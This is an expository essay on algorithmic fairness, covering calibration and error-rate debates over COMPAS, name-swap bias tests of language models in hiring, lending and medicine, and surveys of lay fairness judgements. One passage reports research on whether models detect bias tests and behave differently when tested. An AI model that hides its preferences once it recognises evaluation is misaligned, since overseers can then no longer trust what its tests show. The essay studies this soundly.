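Hedden argues only briefly for calibration. If a score of 8 meant a different chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, anyone using it would have to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's race. That seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

Hu (2024) replies in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. Hu imagines a program that gives a score of 8 to people of two races, two ages and two sexes. If the eight resulting groups are equally large and have the outcome at these rates, the score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex.

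| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Emily is white, female and 20, and has a score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. To say what the score means for Emily, we need to know which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no agreed solution. Calibration by race doesn't solve it, so it can't guarantee that Emily's 8 means the same as an 8 for Jamal, a 35-year-old Black man.

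COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County didn't use.

Requiring calibration for every possible group would not help, because only a perfect predictor could achieve it. For any other program, we can define a group of exactly the people about whom it is wrong. Computer scientists have developed multicalibration methods, which calibrate scores for many overlapping groups at once. Hu accepts that these may improve accuracy, but they still leave some groups out.

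A defender of calibration could claim only that an 8 means the same on average for Black people as for white people, whatever it means for Emily. Hu grants this but thinks it offers individuals little comfort, and doubts that it protects them from unfairness "in virtue of" their race. If a judge acts on Emily's score alone, the statistics don't establish that the judge has treated her as a white person, as opposed to a woman or a 20-year-old.

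Hu's argument removes the special advantage that Hedden claims for calibration, but leaves other reasons to want it. If a score were badly miscalibrated by race, a judge who applied one cut-off would hold Black and white defendants to different standards of risk on average. Hu allows that calibration might have another justification, or might help uncover other kinds of unfairness. The chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* goes further, arguing that we don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring and shouldn't hold programs to a different standard.

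### What unequal errors are evidence of

Robert Long, another philosopher, rejects equal false positive rates as a requirement. A person wrongly labelled higher risk can complain about the mistake, but in Long's view her group's false positive rate doesn't show that belonging to the group made the mistake more likely. The rate also depends on who else is in the group. If Broward County had assessed another 1,630 Black people, all of whom received low scores and did not reoffend, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen to 23.5%, the same as for white defendants. The original defendants' COMPAS scores would not have changed.

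Long argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risks and harms of error for each group. If a mistaken detention does more harm to members of one group, perhaps because they are poorer, the court should use a different cut-off for them. This would be fair on Long's view, even though two people with the same score could receive different decisions.

Deborah Hellman also focuses on the harm errors do, but looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. The difference between these ratios could mean that someone considered it less serious to detain a harmless Black person than a harmless white one. It could also result from different base rates, since COMPAS labelled everyone by the same ranges of scores. Hellman therefore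 treats an unequal ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

David Gray Grant, who defends a version of equalized odds, takes unequal errors more seriously because disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his work. Someone from a poor neighbourhood who will never reoffend may have no way to show this if a program counts her neighbourhood against her. In Hedden's example, by contrast, the rooms do not influence the coins. How serious an error is also depends on its consequences. If courts used COMPAS to offer people helpful services instead of to detain them, a higher false positive rate would hardly be a grievance.

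Benjamin Eva proposes another criterion, base rate tracking, under which differences between groups' average scores must match the differences between their base rates. Strictly calibrated scores always satisfy it, since each group's average score then equals its base rate, so the coin example is not a counterexample to it. Eva argues that calibration demands too much. In one example, a program gives the same score to some young drivers with a 3.75% risk and some old drivers with a 2.5% risk, which disadvantages the old drivers, but at another score the error favours old drivers by enough to compensate. Eva considers the program fair to both age groups. Hu objects that this does not help the safe old drivers, who are still worse off than comparable young ones. The Encyclopedia questions the intuition that different risks call for different scores, because airport security seems fair precisely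 when it screens everyone alike.

Fabian Beigang tries to reconcile equalized odds and predictive parity by applying them to matched pairs, people from different groups who are alike in every respect except the protected one. If matched people are also equally likely to reoffend, the matched groups have equal base rates, which removes the main obstacle to satisfying both criteria. The result depends on which traits we match. In a related comparison, ProPublica adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher-risk score from COMPAS. COMPAS also uses answers about work, housing and friends. Matching on those as well could remove much of the remaining gap, but anyone who considers such circumstances part of what race is would deny that the matched people differ only in race.

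## Testing language models by changing details about a person

Measuring equalized odds or predictive parity requires a record of what happened after each decision. Tests of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually lack this record because the applicants and patients in them are invented. Most testers therefore use noninterference and check whether a model's answer changes when only the protected input changes.

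A language model takes in free text, called a prompt, and writes text in reply, so it has no separate field for race or sex. Testers have to write the protected input into the text. They might take a résumé with the name left blank and put "Greg" in one copy and "Tyrone" in the other. If t(g, u) is the text that combines a name associated with group g with the other details u, and P is the model, the requirement is

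P(t(g₁, u)) = P(t(g₂, u)).

Other tests change a pronoun or state the person's race outright.

Many models generate text partly at random, so their answers can change even when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call the rate of such changes the noise floor. They cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues on a clinical program that took a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about moving patients to intensive care and 17.9% for those about controlled drugs. If 18% of a model's opioid decisions change on a rerun and 18% change when the name is changed, the name may have made no difference, unless the changes that follow the new name mostly favour one group.

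### Current models in hiring, lending and medicine

In most of the 2026 tests, changing a name makes little difference on average, and any gaps tend to favour groups that have historically faced discrimination.

The largest hiring study is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), who wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job advertisements. The two candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Fourteen models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a telephone interview. A second set of pairs compared men with women. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five of the models.

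| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured White names. Its gap was larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human recruiters when they sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Of the other thirteen models, all from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, though two of those gaps could be due to chance given the number of models tested, and four showed no clear difference. The largest gaps in this direction were 3.01 points by race, for a small Llama model, and 5.80 points by sex, for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers, in training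 models to behave acceptably, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. They regard a gap in either direction as unequal treatment.

Names can affect a model's answers even when the gap is near zero. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, favoring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The reported gap is the difference between those two counts, 510 pairs or 2.12%. But all 1,396 pairs violate noninterference, and Teuber and Beckert's fairness spread would count them all, giving 5.8%. Each of the later models, including those with no clear gap, also gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. Gao and colleagues used the setting that makes answers most repeatable, but it doesn't remove all randomness, so some of these differences may be noise.

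In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applicants at a time. This produced 36 planned comparisons between groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of them would look like real differences by chance, so the researchers used a stricter threshold, and none of the 36 met it. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in some of the rankings to test their method. It reliably detected the larger disparities but not the smallest, so it could also have missed small real differences.

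Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, likewise found little or no bias when four models assessed 210 résumés. The study used names associated with race and ethnicity, as well as Indian surnames associated with castes that India's constitution protects. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income and loan but different names. The study found no racial gap in approvals or in how strongly the models leaned towards approval.

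The medical results are less consistent. Doctors in the United States give less pain treatment to patients from racial minorities than to white patients, and Young and Matthews wanted to know whether models had learned to do the same from medical writing. They described patients with conditions such as a broken thigh bone, a sickle cell crisis or a migraine, and varied race and sex by stating them or by changing the name. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations. In this study, the larger of two, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the models' estimates of pain differed by less than one point out of ten. The evidence on treatment is weaker, since the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. A hospital's choice of model would matter far more than the patient's name,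 since the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses under one configuration and 93% under another.

Other medical studies have found large differences. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues presented 1,000 emergency cases to nine models, with 32 versions of each patient. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others. An extra procedure may be better care or a needless risk, so it is hard to say whom such differences favour. An earlier study by Young and Matthews found that changing a patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. They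 also describe a study that judged triage decisions by what later happened to the patients. In that study, mentions of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

Studies have disagreed about the direction of bias since the first large tests. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used a language model to help generate 70 kinds of decision, wrote prompts for them, and gave the prompts to Claude 2.0. In some settings, Claude was more likely to decide in favour of women, non-binary people and non-white people, and less likely to decide in favour of older people. Both tendencies shrank considerably when the prompt stated that discrimination is illegal, or asked Claude to consider how to avoid it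 before deciding. Yet several studies from the next two years found that models disadvantaged women and minorities. In one by Nghiem and colleagues, two models preferred women when choosing among job candidates but recommended lower salaries for them when considering one candidate at a time.

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) argues that the direction of a model's bias depends largely on the form of the question. Lukk wrote appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, modelled on a crowdfunding site, attached names associated with different groups, and gave them to 14 models. When the models rated appeals one at a time, they favoured minority claimants. When they ranked several together, they penalised some of the same groups. The differences were small, at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The reason a person needed money, such as being laid off or drinking,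 mattered far more than the name.

The models also behaved differently when the test was less obvious. If several appeals were identical except for the names, the models usually divided the money equally. Lukk disguised other tests by also varying the stories, pairing each race with each story equally often. When the models had $10,000 to distribute, the racial differences averaged $36 in the obvious tests and $121 in the disguised ones.

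Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and triage, and didn't find it. Their models rated Black job applicants slightly higher, by about half as much as in Lukk's study, but the difference fell short of their corrected significance threshold. When they reran Lukk's original appeals, both effects had the same direction as published, though neither was distinguishable from zero. Their rankings allowed ties, so the reversal may still appear when a model has to put equal applicants in order. The advantage of being listed first was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the two differed.

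The results also complicate the idea that models conceal a preference when they notice a test. The models gave equal rank to every set of applications that differed only in the applicants' names, but they did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When asked what the request was for, they described both kinds as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the disguised tests. The disguised tests therefore give better evidence of how a model would treat real applicants.

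### What a change of name misses

A name can suggest more than race or sex. If a model rates Tyrone below Greg, the cause may be an assumption about class, or something peculiar to those two names. Using several names per group reduces the effect of any one name's peculiarities, but it doesn't separate race from class if most of the names in a group suggest the same class. This problem is a practical form of the dispute over whether anyone can vary race alone.

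A name test also leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged. A model that marked down graduates of historically Black universities or members of women's sports clubs would pass, because both copies of each résumé would list the same university and clubs. The test therefore comes closer to measuring the direct effect of race or sex than the total effect.

The model may not even connect the name with a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models to guess the race of the person writing. GPT-5.2 correctly identified 99.3% of Black users who stated their race, but only 9% to 36% of those with distinctively Black names, depending on the list of names. For Llama 3.1, the range was 5% to 11%. An equal result in a name test could therefore mean that the model treats Black and white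 people alike, or that it did not infer race from the names.

The main part of their study used 14.8 million prompts in which people asked for medical, legal or salary advice. The researchers chose questions whose right answer didn't depend on race or sex, and signalled race by name, by an explicit statement, by an earlier conversation with the chatbot, or by dialect. In the dialect version, for example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". For each signal, they compared the answers for Black and white users.

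In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two signals led to opposite conclusions about which race received the more favourable answers. A test using only one signal would have contradicted the majority of the signals about a third of the time. Names seldom disagreed with the majority, while dialect did in six of the nine cases. One model, OLMo-2, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers varied more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It was apparently responding to the wording itself. Someone who speaks that dialect gets different advice whether or not the model infers their race, and a test that changes only names would miss the difference.

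Tripathy and Buckmann looked for traces of race inside the models. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average numbers for applications with White names from those for applications with Black names. The difference grew through almost the whole model, even though the models approved both groups equally. Adding a magnified version of this difference to the middle layers could reverse nearly all of the mortgage decisions. The effect was much stronger in one direction than in the other, and which direction was stronger varied between models. The experiment shows that a model can approve both groups equally and still contain information about race that can change its decisions. It doesn't show that the models would discriminate in ordinary use, because the smallest addition tested was five times the average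 difference at that layer.

The same kind of access can also be used to reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made hiring prompts more realistic, because a model that treats names alike in a bare test question may not do so when the prompt includes a real employer's instructions. They then edited the model's internal representation of race and sex. This kind of edit sets the part of the representation that distinguishes the groups to the same value for everyone, whatever name or pronoun the prompt contains. Unlike deleting the name, it can also affect information the model has inferred from other details.

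### What developers measure

People more often use chatbots to write their own résumés than to judge other people's. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) therefore focuses on fairness towards the user rather than towards people the model evaluates. Some chatbots store the user's name, so a tester can change the stored name and compare the replies to the same request. Differences too subtle for any one user to notice might still reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users. The method works for a single reply but not for a whole recorded conversation, because a real user who received a different first reply might have written something else next. OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-5.6 still included a first-person fairness evaluation.

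Anthropic publishes results from a different kind of test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which of them was forgetful. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember people's names, so the right answer is the 22-year-old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports 100% accuracy on the ambiguous questions and 89.9% on those with enough information to answer. The previous Mythos model scored 99.9% and 84.1%. The new model's errors on questions with enough information leaned slightly away from stereotypes.

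The second figure is necessary because a program that always answered "unknown" would get every ambiguous question right and every other question wrong.

### When the answer should change

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. US law on compulsory military service applies to men but not women. If a user asks whether a particular person could be drafted, a model that gives the same answer for a man and a woman is wrong about one of them.

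*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) defines difference awareness as the ability to treat groups differently where that is appropriate. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios and tested ten models. Some questions, such as the one about the draft, depend on facts, and others depend on values. They suggest, for instance, that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, so a model that judged the two insults equally harmful would miss that difference. They distinguish both kinds of question from tests that measure only which groups a model associates with which ideas.

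They found that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness, so a model can do well on ordinary bias tests and still fail to distinguish between groups when it should. Existing methods of reducing bias may make this worse. For example, a model that has learned to ignore sex whenever a prompt mentions it will make more consistent hiring decisions but give worse answers to questions about the military draft.

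This is a problem for noninterference itself as a requirement on a language model, because noninterference must hold for every value of the other inputs, which here include the question. A lender can handle exceptions by writing them down in advance, as Beckert and colleagues recommend for the use of age in loans. A chatbot's developer would have to do this for every question anyone might ask, and people would disagree about which of the questions about values should be exceptions.

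Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue more broadly that none of the formal criteria, except trivial ones, can carry over to general-purpose models, even on its own. They give three reasons. Unawareness is impossible because these models learn from text full of information about race and sex, and outsiders can see little of what the models do with it. Criteria that require search engines and similar systems to treat content producers fairly can become obsolete when a model absorbs and redistributes that content on a huge scale. Finally, fairness requires different things for different populations and tasks, in too many combinations for one model to satisfy.

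The last of these arguments is the hardest to avoid, but it counts against certifying a model for every use at once. An employer who uses one fixed prompt to screen résumés for one job has a decision rule much like the bank's, and can test whether changing a name changes the result. Roy and colleagues take this approach when they assess a whole hiring system, including its prompts and screening rules, instead of the model alone. The result holds only for that system. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a model that passes with one form of question may fail with another, and users of an open-ended chatbot choose the questions.

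## What people ordinarily mean by fairness

What people call fair outside technical writing differs from the formal criteria at least sometimes. For example, a chatbot that correctly gives different answers for a man and a woman about whether they could be drafted breaks noninterference, but few people would call it unfair. Everyday fairness also consists of several ideas that can conflict with each other.

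### Five ideas in one word

One idea is that like cases deserve like treatment. If two employees arrive equally late and the manager fines only one of them, the fined employee has a grievance even if the rules allow the fine. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that the idea has a constant part, the precept "Treat like cases alike", and a varying part, the standard for deciding which cases are alike. The precept settles little without the standard. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. ProPublica found that people who later behaved alike had received different labels, while Northpointe found that people with the same label later behaved alike.

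People also call a result fair when everyone gets what they deserve. If two friends earn $300 for painting a house, and one works ten hours and the other five, a fair split by this standard is $200 and $100. Psychologists call this principle equity. In 1975 Morton Deutsch discussed it alongside two competing principles, equality and need, and asked what determines which one people apply. Later writers added entitlement, under which people receive benefits because of a status they already have, such as their occupation or social origin.

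Need can justify a larger share for someone who has done nothing to earn it. A food bank gives more to a family of five than to a person living alone. In medicine, giving priority to need can conflict with doing the most good, because the sickest patient is not always the one treatment would help most. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* found that people in North America and Europe favoured procedures that maximise benefits, though their ratings also reflected principles that conflict with that aim.

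The philosopher John Broome offered a more general account in his 1990 paper *Fairness*. He distinguished claims, which are reasons to give a person something because we owe it to them, from other reasons, such as the good it would do for everybody else. Broome held that fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. In one of his examples, someone must go on a mission that will probably be fatal, and one candidate has talents that make success more likely. Her talents are a reason to send her, but they don't weaken her claim to be spared. Sending her without a lottery might be the best decision, but it would be unfair to her. A lottery is the fair way to allocate something indivisible among people with equal claims, because it gives each an equal chance.

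The last idea concerns how someone makes a decision, whatever the result. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six rules for a fair procedure: it should be consistent, free of bias, based on accurate information, open to correction, representative of the people it affects, and ethical. E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people value a hearing partly because it may get them a better result and partly because it shows that others take them seriously. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students thought a work goal had been set more fairly if they could give their views, even when they did so only after the experimenter had set it.

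Being able to change a result may do more to make it seem fair than having it explained. According to *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues found that people judged a computer's division of goods fairer when they could alter it, but not when the procedure and outcome were explained to them. Other studies have found that explanations do help. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the evidence, found that the effect of an explanation varied with its style and the context.

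### Comparative and non-comparative complaints

In everyday speech, people call a decision unfair either because of how it treats them compared with others or because it is wrong however others are treated. An employee who has been fined for lateness might make the first complaint by saying "you fined me and not him" and the second by saying "I wasn't late", which would be just as good a complaint if the manager had wrongly fined the whole office. The philosopher Joel Feinberg divided justice along these lines in 1974, starting from the idea that "justice consists in giving a person his due" and noting that what a person is due only sometimes depends on how others fare. Some writers reserve the word "fairness" for comparative complaints and call the others matters of justice.

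The two kinds of complaint call for different remedies. Treating somebody else worse can resolve a comparative complaint. A court could equalise COMPAS's false positive rates in ProPublica's data by giving the higher-risk label to about 320 more white defendants who would not reoffend. That would resolve the comparative complaint about race, but it would not help a harmless Black defendant who objects to being called dangerous.

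Nearly all the formal criteria express comparative complaints, since their equations compare one group with another, or one person with another real or imagined person. The table matches the criteria with the five ideas.

| Everyday idea | Closest formal criterion | What the criterion leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Like cases alike | Noninterference, individual fairness | Which differences between people matter |
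| Desert | Equalized odds | Whether deserving people succeed at all, as long as they succeed equally often in each group |
| Need | None | Everything, unless someone includes need in the outcome or the permitted inputs |
| Claims in proportion to strength | Individual fairness, in part | How strong each claim is, and whether stronger claims get more |
| Fair procedure | Noninterference, for consistency and impartiality | A hearing, an explanation and a way to correct mistakes |

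Individual fairness covers only half of Broome's principle. It limits how differently a program may treat similar people but never requires the program to treat anyone differently, so a rule that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies it. Under Broome's principle, that rule is unfair if some people have stronger claims than others.

Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, see a similar gap. They find some affinity between demographic parity and ideas about fair shares, but think formal criteria are especially likely to miss respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. Their framework, which they have yet to test, includes the hypothesis that people judge a system by their own, possibly mistaken, understanding of how it works. If they are right, a system could satisfy a formal criterion and still seem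 unfair to someone who misunderstands it.

### Decisions that pass a formal test and still seem unfair

A bank could decide every application by tossing a coin. Among the 1,000 applicants in the earlier trial, it would approve about half of group A and half of group B. It would approve about 270 of the 540 people in A who would repay and 130 of the 260 in B, so the error rates would also be equal. Changing an applicant's group would not change how the coin landed, so the method would satisfy noninterference and counterfactual fairness. It would also satisfy individual fairness, because everyone would have the same chance of approval. Of the main criteria, it would fail only predictive parity, because 90% of the approved applicants in A would repay, compared with 65% in B.

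If a bank decided loans by tossing a coin, an applicant who had repaid every debt for twenty years would have reason to complain. The coin gives her the same chance as someone who has never repaid anything, so it treats unlike cases alike and ignores what she has done to deserve a loan. She also can't appeal, because the bank has no reasons for her to dispute. Lotteries seem fair for jury service or for places at an oversubscribed school, where the candidates have roughly equal claims. A bank that refused everybody would satisfy the same fairness criteria as the coin. That policy might be foolish, but on Broome's account it would not even be unfair to applicants with equal claims.

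*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a test of Retorio, software that assesses job applicants by video. When the journalists Elisa Harlan and Oliver Schnuck digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video, the same candidate received a much higher score. Adding glasses also raised the score.

This result doesn't show that the tool depends on race or sex. If bookshelves are equally common in every group's homes, the tool could pass every test of noninterference and demographic parity for race and sex. A candidate who sat in front of a blank wall could still object that furniture has nothing to do with the job. Her complaint doesn't depend on which group she belongs to or on whether another candidate had a bookshelf.

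Individual fairness can express this complaint if the distance measure assigns zero distance to two candidates who differ only in their furniture. An auditor could also include the background in the protected input, G. Both remedies require someone to anticipate every irrelevant feature that a learned program might pick up, such as the bookshelf, the glasses or the lighting. Narayanan uses the case in a wider argument that fairness criteria distract from whether such tools work at all.

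Strict impartiality can also seem unfair. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical system that automatically fines everyone who drives above the speed limit. It treats politicians and ordinary citizens alike, but it also fines someone rushing to see a sick relative in hospital. An exception for emergencies would help, but a driver with some other good excuse would still need a person to hear it. Narayanan describes the same problem in systems that have accused people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data, without giving them a chance to appeal.

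### Decisions that fail a formal test and still seem fair

An employer might give a written test for a job that involves little reading, allowing candidates 60 minutes, or 75 if they have a disability that slows their reading. If disability is the protected input, this breaks noninterference, because a candidate who needs 70 minutes passes with the disability on record and fails without it. Most people would probably consider the extra time fair, because a single time limit would measure reading speed instead of the skill that the job requires. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people accepted affirmative action more readily for some groups, including people with disabilities, than for others.

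Medical diagnosis often uses sex in the same way. The World Health Organization's usual cut-off for anaemia is 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant. A program that follows it will report anaemia in a man with a level of 125 but not in a woman with the same level. Removing sex from the program's inputs would give both patients the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them. A hospital can keep a formal guarantee by classifying this use of sex as permitted, as with restricted information flow, but someone still has to decide which differences between the sexes are relevant.

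Despite these examples, fairness doesn't always require attention to real differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, which it takes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Passengers differ in how likely they are to carry a weapon, yet scanning everyone's bags seems fair. People may object if staff search some passengers more thoroughly because of their estimated risk.

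The airport and the coin-tossing bank both ignore information that would improve their decisions, but only the bank seems unfair. One likely reason is that a scan takes a few minutes, while a loan may decide whether someone can buy a house. If screening took six hours, more people might want the airport to use what it knows about risk. Another likely reason is that good borrowers have done something to earn a loan, whereas nobody earns an exemption from a scan. Singling a person out for a search can also be an insult. Noninterference holds for every input at once in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

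### Why people object to an input

The examples so far rely on the reader's own sense of fairness, but researchers have also asked larger numbers of people. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS takes as input. Participants rated how fair it would be to use each kind when deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. The table shows the results for seven of the ten kinds, from the 196 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The remaining answers were neutral.

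| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Drug and alcohol abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

More than half of the participants objected to five of the ten inputs, although none of the ten was race or sex. To explain why, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed eight considerations. An input might be unreliable, irrelevant, private or outside the person's control. It might not cause the outcome, or it might trap people in a vicious cycle, disadvantage a protected group or result from belonging to one. In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74% of their judgements. They cited reliability and whether the input causes the outcome in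 more than 40% each.

Most formal criteria address only the last two considerations, which concern protected groups. In the main survey, these were the only two of the eight that did not significantly help predict whether someone would call an input fair. A single statistical model using all eight predicted the judgements with about 88% accuracy. Because one model worked for nearly everybody, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people weigh the considerations in much the same way and disagree mainly about the facts, such as whether having friends with criminal records makes someone more likely to offend.

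That would be encouraging, since evidence can settle some factual disputes. But the same participants gave both sets of ratings, and someone who already disliked an input may have rated it irrelevant for that reason. People rated the eight considerations almost the same way when they weren't asked about fairness, which rules out an effect of asking about fairness but not an effect of the dislike. Participants also disagreed most about causes, including whether group membership causes an input, and scholars dispute whether that question has a purely factual answer.

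A more recent study also found objections to irrelevant inputs. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) showed people without expertise in AI the German credit data that includes Alice's application, and asked which of the 20 recorded facts a lender's decisions should not discriminate on. The 26 participants in the analysis chose about six facts each. The most common choices were sex and being a foreign worker, with 21 votes each, and age, with 20. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a telephone, which no discrimination law protects, and one of them called its use "just nonsense". These participants were using the idea of a protected input to make a complaint about relevance, much like the one about the bookshelf.

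### Which criterion comes closest

*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) is the best-known attempt to match a formal criterion with ordinary judgement. Each participant saw pictures of ten people, marked by race and sex, with two programs' predictions and the actual outcomes. The participant said which program was more discriminatory, then saw another pair, up to 20 times. Software chose each new pair to distinguish between four rules the participant might be applying: equal rates of positive predictions (demographic parity), equal accuracy, equal false discovery rates and equal false negative rates.

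A hundred people judged predictions of crime, and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer. Demographic parity matched the answers of 80% of the first group and 73% of the second. The researchers had expected equal error rates to fit best for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Simulated participants who answered at random seldom matched demographic parity, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result.

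But demographic parity is also the easiest of the four measures to see in a picture, because it doesn't require comparing the predictions with what happened. One participant explained a choice by writing that the program "expected only black females to reoffend". To check whether the difficulty of the other measures explained the result, the researchers tried a version that calculated all four for the participants. Demographic parity then matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The researchers regard the result as robust, though nine is less than half and the samples were small.

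Luo and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They explained eight formal criteria to their participants and let them pick one for each fact they wanted to protect, or design their own. Nobody chose demographic parity. The most popular choice, with 31 selections, was what Luo and colleagues call counterfactual fairness. Their definition requires the decision to stay the same when one fact changes and all the others do not, which is noninterference. Participants' own designs came second with 28, and 20 of the 26 people used different criteria for different facts. *EARN Fairness* (2024) found no agreement on a criterion among 18 lay participants. Only two supported group fairness, as distinct from fairness between subgroups or between individuals.

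Much of this conflict may come from the options participants were given. Srivastava and colleagues offered only criteria that compare groups, so participants could not express a preference for noninterference. Luo and colleagues offered criteria of both kinds but had far fewer participants. They also excluded four other people who thought a lender should judge only who can afford to repay, because these four were concerned with how to build the program rather than with its results. One of them wanted everyone to face "the same litmus paper". Excluding them makes views about outcomes clearer, but it removes some of the people who cared most about desert and consistent procedure.

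Participants in other experiments have preferred different criteria. Lima and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues, who found a preference for equalized odds in predicting child maltreatment, and Harrison and colleagues, who found a preference for equal false positive rates in bail decisions.

### Equal shares and deserved shares

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tests more directly whether people judge fairness by what each person deserves. A loan officer has $50,000 to lend, and two applicants each want all of it. Participants rated the fairness of giving everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, splitting the money equally, or dividing it in proportion to the two rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional shares are about $31,800 and $18,200.

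In the first experiment, 200 Americans each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates. They rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for every pair, even for rates of 55% and 50%, where the two splits differ by only about $1,200 per applicant. They also rated the proportional split fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, except when the gap between the rates was very large, where the ratings did not clearly differ. A second experiment with 1,800 people mostly confirmed the preference for the proportional split. The result resembles Broome's principle if a good repayment record gives someone a stronger claim to a loan.

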